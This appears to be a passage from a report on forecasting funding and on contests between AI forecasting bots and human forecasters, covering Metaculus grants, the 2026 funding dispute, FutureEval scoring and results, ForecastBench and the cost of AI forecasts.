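Most documented uses of the forecasts are citations. News sites such as The Decoder have reported the medians, and Longterm Wiki cites the general question in its pages on AI self-improvement and the trade-offs of faster AI development. These citations show that people notice the forecasts, but no decision is publicly known to have changed because of either AGI median. Open Philanthropy scored the tournament it had commissioned, but Prieto's analysis mentions no grant that depended on the results.

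Narrow coverage is another limitation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026 that Metaculus and prediction markets cover only a small number of general-interest questions (Alexander, 2026). A government office deciding on a particular safety rule will rarely find an existing question about it. Alexander was mainly writing about AI systems that can answer questions these platforms don't cover.

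### The 2026 dispute over funding

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued that effective altruists, who try to direct money where it does the most good, should stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made money on prediction markets, so he was arguing against an activity that gave him status. He estimated that the movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting and saw no demonstrable gains.

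Abramovitch thought supporters had started with a tool and looked for problems it might solve. He argued that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay teams to produce them or subsidize markets on important questions, but the money had gone to platforms and software. He accepted that a few speculative grants could be worthwhile if one of them might succeed enormously, but he thought funders who reason this way must also stop when none does. He pointed to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria as a comparison.

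Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that forecasts of AI timelines already have large effects. He said that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours uses them in its advice and that they influence AI companies and public debate. He also said that his institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that he could not publish most of the details. He disclosed his position as a conflict of interest and said he was mostly giving his personal view.

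He did give one public example. Participants in his institute's tournament on existential risk predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and he had been told that this helped prompt Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better ones. He admitted he was disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and unsure whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future.

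Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. Another participant in the discussion made the stronger point that influence on careers or policy is a benefit only if the forecasts pushed people in the right direction, and that Rosenberg had not shown that they did.

Abramovitch's criticism applies directly to Metaculus. Platform grants made up about 95% of what Open Philanthropy gave it, and the funder published neither targets nor an evaluation. But his figures need some adjusting. Metaculus's known grants total about $13 million, roughly an eighth of the $100 million he cited. He also wrote that it still received millions of dollars a year, which fits 2024 but not the $750,000 on record for 2025. Malaria nets are also a hard standard for any source of public information to meet. Rosenberg preferred to compare his institute with research groups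 and think tanks, and that comparison suits Metaculus too, because their benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure.

Rosenberg's defence offers Metaculus only limited support, because his confidential work and his public example both belong to his own institute, which he distinguished from forecasting platforms. He said that platforms rarely attract the experts policymakers rely on, a criticism that largely applies to Metaculus. He also said that prediction markets are bad at long-range questions and discourage people from sharing their reasoning. This applies only partly to Metaculus, because its forecasters do not trade and its Pro Forecasters explain their reasoning.

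His argument about timelines is the most relevant to the two AGI questions, but his examples were the *AI 2027* scenario, a prediction by the chief executive of Anthropic and a survey of AI researchers. Even at 80,000 Hours, the link to Metaculus is unclear. Todd wrote an article for 80,000 Hours in March 2025 on the chance of AGI by 2030, and he said its core claim was that four technical drivers of AI progress would continue. Someone who planned around the Metaculus median for general AI instead would have used 2030 in February 2025, 2033 by October and 2030 again a year later.

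## Contests between human forecasters and AI systems

In July 2024 Metaculus began testing bots against its Pro Forecasters on the same questions. That year Open Philanthropy made a $532,400 grant for a series of such tournaments but did not say which seasons the money covered. The first four, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025, are the most likely, because Metaculus' *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3* announced a series of four quarterly tournaments with $30,000 in prizes each. Those prizes total $120,000, or 23% of the grant. The rest could have paid for question writing, software and the Pro Forecasters' fees.

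The funding for the later seasons is less clear. Metaculus held a bot tournament in fall 2025 and introduced the name FutureEval for the whole project in February 2026. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026), developers now compete for $175,000 a year, including $50,000 in each four-month season. When it announced the summer 2026 season, Metaculus (2026) acknowledged donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI towards entrants' AI costs. The prizes and the Pro Forecasters' fees may have come from Metaculus's general budget, which included the earlier platform grants. The funder's July 2025 list has no second award for these contests.

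The AI companies have an interest in the results because the bots run on their models, but they cannot influence how a question about Tesla's deliveries resolves. Their donations could still affect which models people enter. Few developers used OpenAI's o3 in the second quarter of 2025, apparently because of its cost, although Metaculus's own simple o3 bot finished second out of 96.

### How a season works

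*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the season that ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus wrote 327 questions about future events, on subjects from elections to gasoline prices, and later annulled 30 of them.

Asking about future events keeps bots from having access to the answers. Testing a bot on old questions is quicker, but the model may have seen the answers in training, or its search tool may find an article written after the event. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot based on such a test. The bot's Brier score on 177 old Metaculus questions was 0.0934, better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that the bot won only after a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd. Without the correction it scored 0.0999, and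 an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

A bot could score well on live questions by copying people, so Metaculus hid the Pro Forecasters' answers from the bots. From the start of the series, it also favored questions that people could not easily look up on other forecasting sites.

A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Developers could improve their bots during the season. Metaculus required each bot to post its reasoning and each developer to let the company inspect the code. Metaculus ran more than 60 of the 173 bots itself, using different models and mostly the same short prompt.

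Metaculus picked 100 of the questions, largely at random, for ten Pro Forecasters to answer. They had three days for each question, and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, so neither side had much fresher news than the other. One question proved too ambiguous to score, leaving 99 for the comparison.

Metaculus then ranked the bots on the questions the Pro Forecasters had not answered and made a team of the top ten. The team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numerical questions. The human team combined its forecasts in the same way.

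Choosing the bots on separate questions matters because some bots will do well by luck. Metaculus gave the example of tossing 100 fair coins five times each, where about three will land heads every time. If Metaculus had picked the ten bots that did best on the 99 shared questions, it would have picked some lucky ones, and the team would have looked better than it was.

Related questions can also distort a ranking, since a single surprise may decide several of them. In 2024 Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). Three related questions would each get a weight of 0.5, so together they would count as one and a half questions. In spring 2026 Metaculus applied weights only to the questions used to rank the bots, and every shared question counted fully.

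### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. Metaculus defines the Peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. With only one opponent, this becomes:

Head-to-head score = 100 × (ln p_bot − ln p_Pro) = 100 × ln(p_bot / p_Pro)

Here p is the probability that each team gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots forecast 70% and the Pro Forecasters forecast 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.8) ≈ −13.4. If it does not, the relevant probabilities are 30% and 20%, and the bots score 100 × (ln 0.3 − ln 0.2) ≈ +40.5.

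If 80% was the right probability, the bots would lose 13.4 points four times out of five and gain 40.5 points the other time, for an average loss of about 2.6 points per question. A persistent error of ten percentage points at this level therefore lowers the average score only slightly and is hard to detect in a hundred questions.

Metaculus averages the scores and applies a t-test, which compares the average with the variation between questions. A gap is statistically significant if equally good teams would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

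### Results of the six comparisons

A negative score below means that the Pro Forecasters did better than the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest score on 1 December 2026. That score's interval is estimated from the reported p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Were the Pro Forecasters significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
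| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 | No (p = 0.935) |

The human team has had the better average every time, but its lead has almost disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pro Forecasters did. By summer 2026 the figure was 99.7%.

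Bots may have improved during the first four seasons too, though the scores do not show it. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and bots struggled with the multiple-choice and numerical questions that Metaculus added in 2025. The Pro Forecasters had also learned to work as a team. Metaculus's bot, which used GPT-4o throughout with small changes, fell from 4th place in the first season to 82nd in the fourth. The number of entrants grew, but stronger competition probably explains most of the drop.

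Better models and the software that developers build around them both contributed to the later gains. This software searches for evidence, divides up the work and combines several forecasts. Metaculus estimated from the fall 2025 season that good software improved results about as much as nine months of progress in the models. By spring 2026, Metaculus's best simple bot had fallen to 18th place.

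The p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such contests, not that there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal. The summer interval also includes a six-point lead for either side, which would matter in practice. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring one, but its interval is wider, so it is not stronger evidence of equality. The change between the two seasons was not significant either (p = 0.784). To halve the width of the spring interval, Metaculus would need about 400 shared questions instead of 99.

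Individual rankings still favor the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten professionals finished above every bot. In spring 2026 they took nine of the top ten places, and in summer they took six, including the first four. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because a larger field gives more bots a chance to place high by luck.

The near-tie also applies only to the best bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, close to the selected team's result in 2024. An organization that uses an ordinary bot is therefore unlikely to get forecasts as accurate as those of professionals.

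Pro Forecasters use AI tools in their research, so FutureEval compares bots working alone with people who can use AI. Its results don't measure how well the professionals would do without these tools, which can improve people's forecasts. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28%.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). On 20 August, partway through the summer Cup, bots held five of the top ten places. The bot laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the forecaster benshindel with 621. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close,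 but compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

Rankings in the Cup depend partly on how many questions an entrant answers. Metaculus normally ranks tournament entrants by their total Peer score and gives 0 for a skipped question, which favors bots that answer every one. In the spring Cup, Metaculus's own bot came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%, but many of the people it beat had answered fewer questions. Among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, in the bottom half.

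The Cup is good evidence that bots outperform most participants, but weaker evidence about how they compare with the best participants. The fall Cup continues until 1 January 2027.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. A linear extrapolation suggested that AI would catch up around November 2026. It had probably done so by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

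Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, where software can easily calculate how often something happened in the past. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment about one-off events.

However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. It acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

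Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised two further objections. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely from a database. AI systems may also be repeating the market prices they receive. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to doubt the result, but a separate analysis, *The Copier Line*, supports the second objection. It found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. If AI systems need good human forecasts as a starting point, they cannot fully replace human forecasters.

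FutureEval avoids the old human forecasts and most of the copying, but has only about 100 shared questions a season. Although the two projects have different weaknesses, results from both indicate that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

### What this means for a funder of human forecasting

AI forecasts cost far less than forecasts from human teams. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a FutureSearch system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put the chance at 5–10%. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. At $8 each, the $5.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus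 in 2022 would buy almost 700,000 AI forecasts. A funder now has little reason to pay a crowd for routine short-term forecasts unless it also wants the discussion, the training or an independent check.

The three answers in the infections example are similar but could all be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so it has not tested long-range forecasts like these, which matter most to a funder concerned with global catastrophes.

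Conditional questions, such as how a new safety rule would change the chance of an accident, are closer to the decisions funders make. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to for his November 2026 article expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can tell cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

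AI systems, like people, tend to underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, but it solved one. Cheap AI forecasts would be of limited help to an AI safety funder if they repeat this mistake.

Turan, Metaculus's chief executive, argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting* in 2024 that accuracy and usefulness are separate problems. He said forecasting research had concentrated on accuracy, and he wanted to find out which forecasts would help someone choose between actions. That work and writing questions with clear answers both become more valuable as forecasts get cheaper to produce. Writing clear questions is still difficult, and Metaculus had to annul about one in eleven of its spring 2026 questions. As long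 as funders want to know whether AI forecasts are better than human ones, somebody has to pay good human forecasters to answer the same questions.
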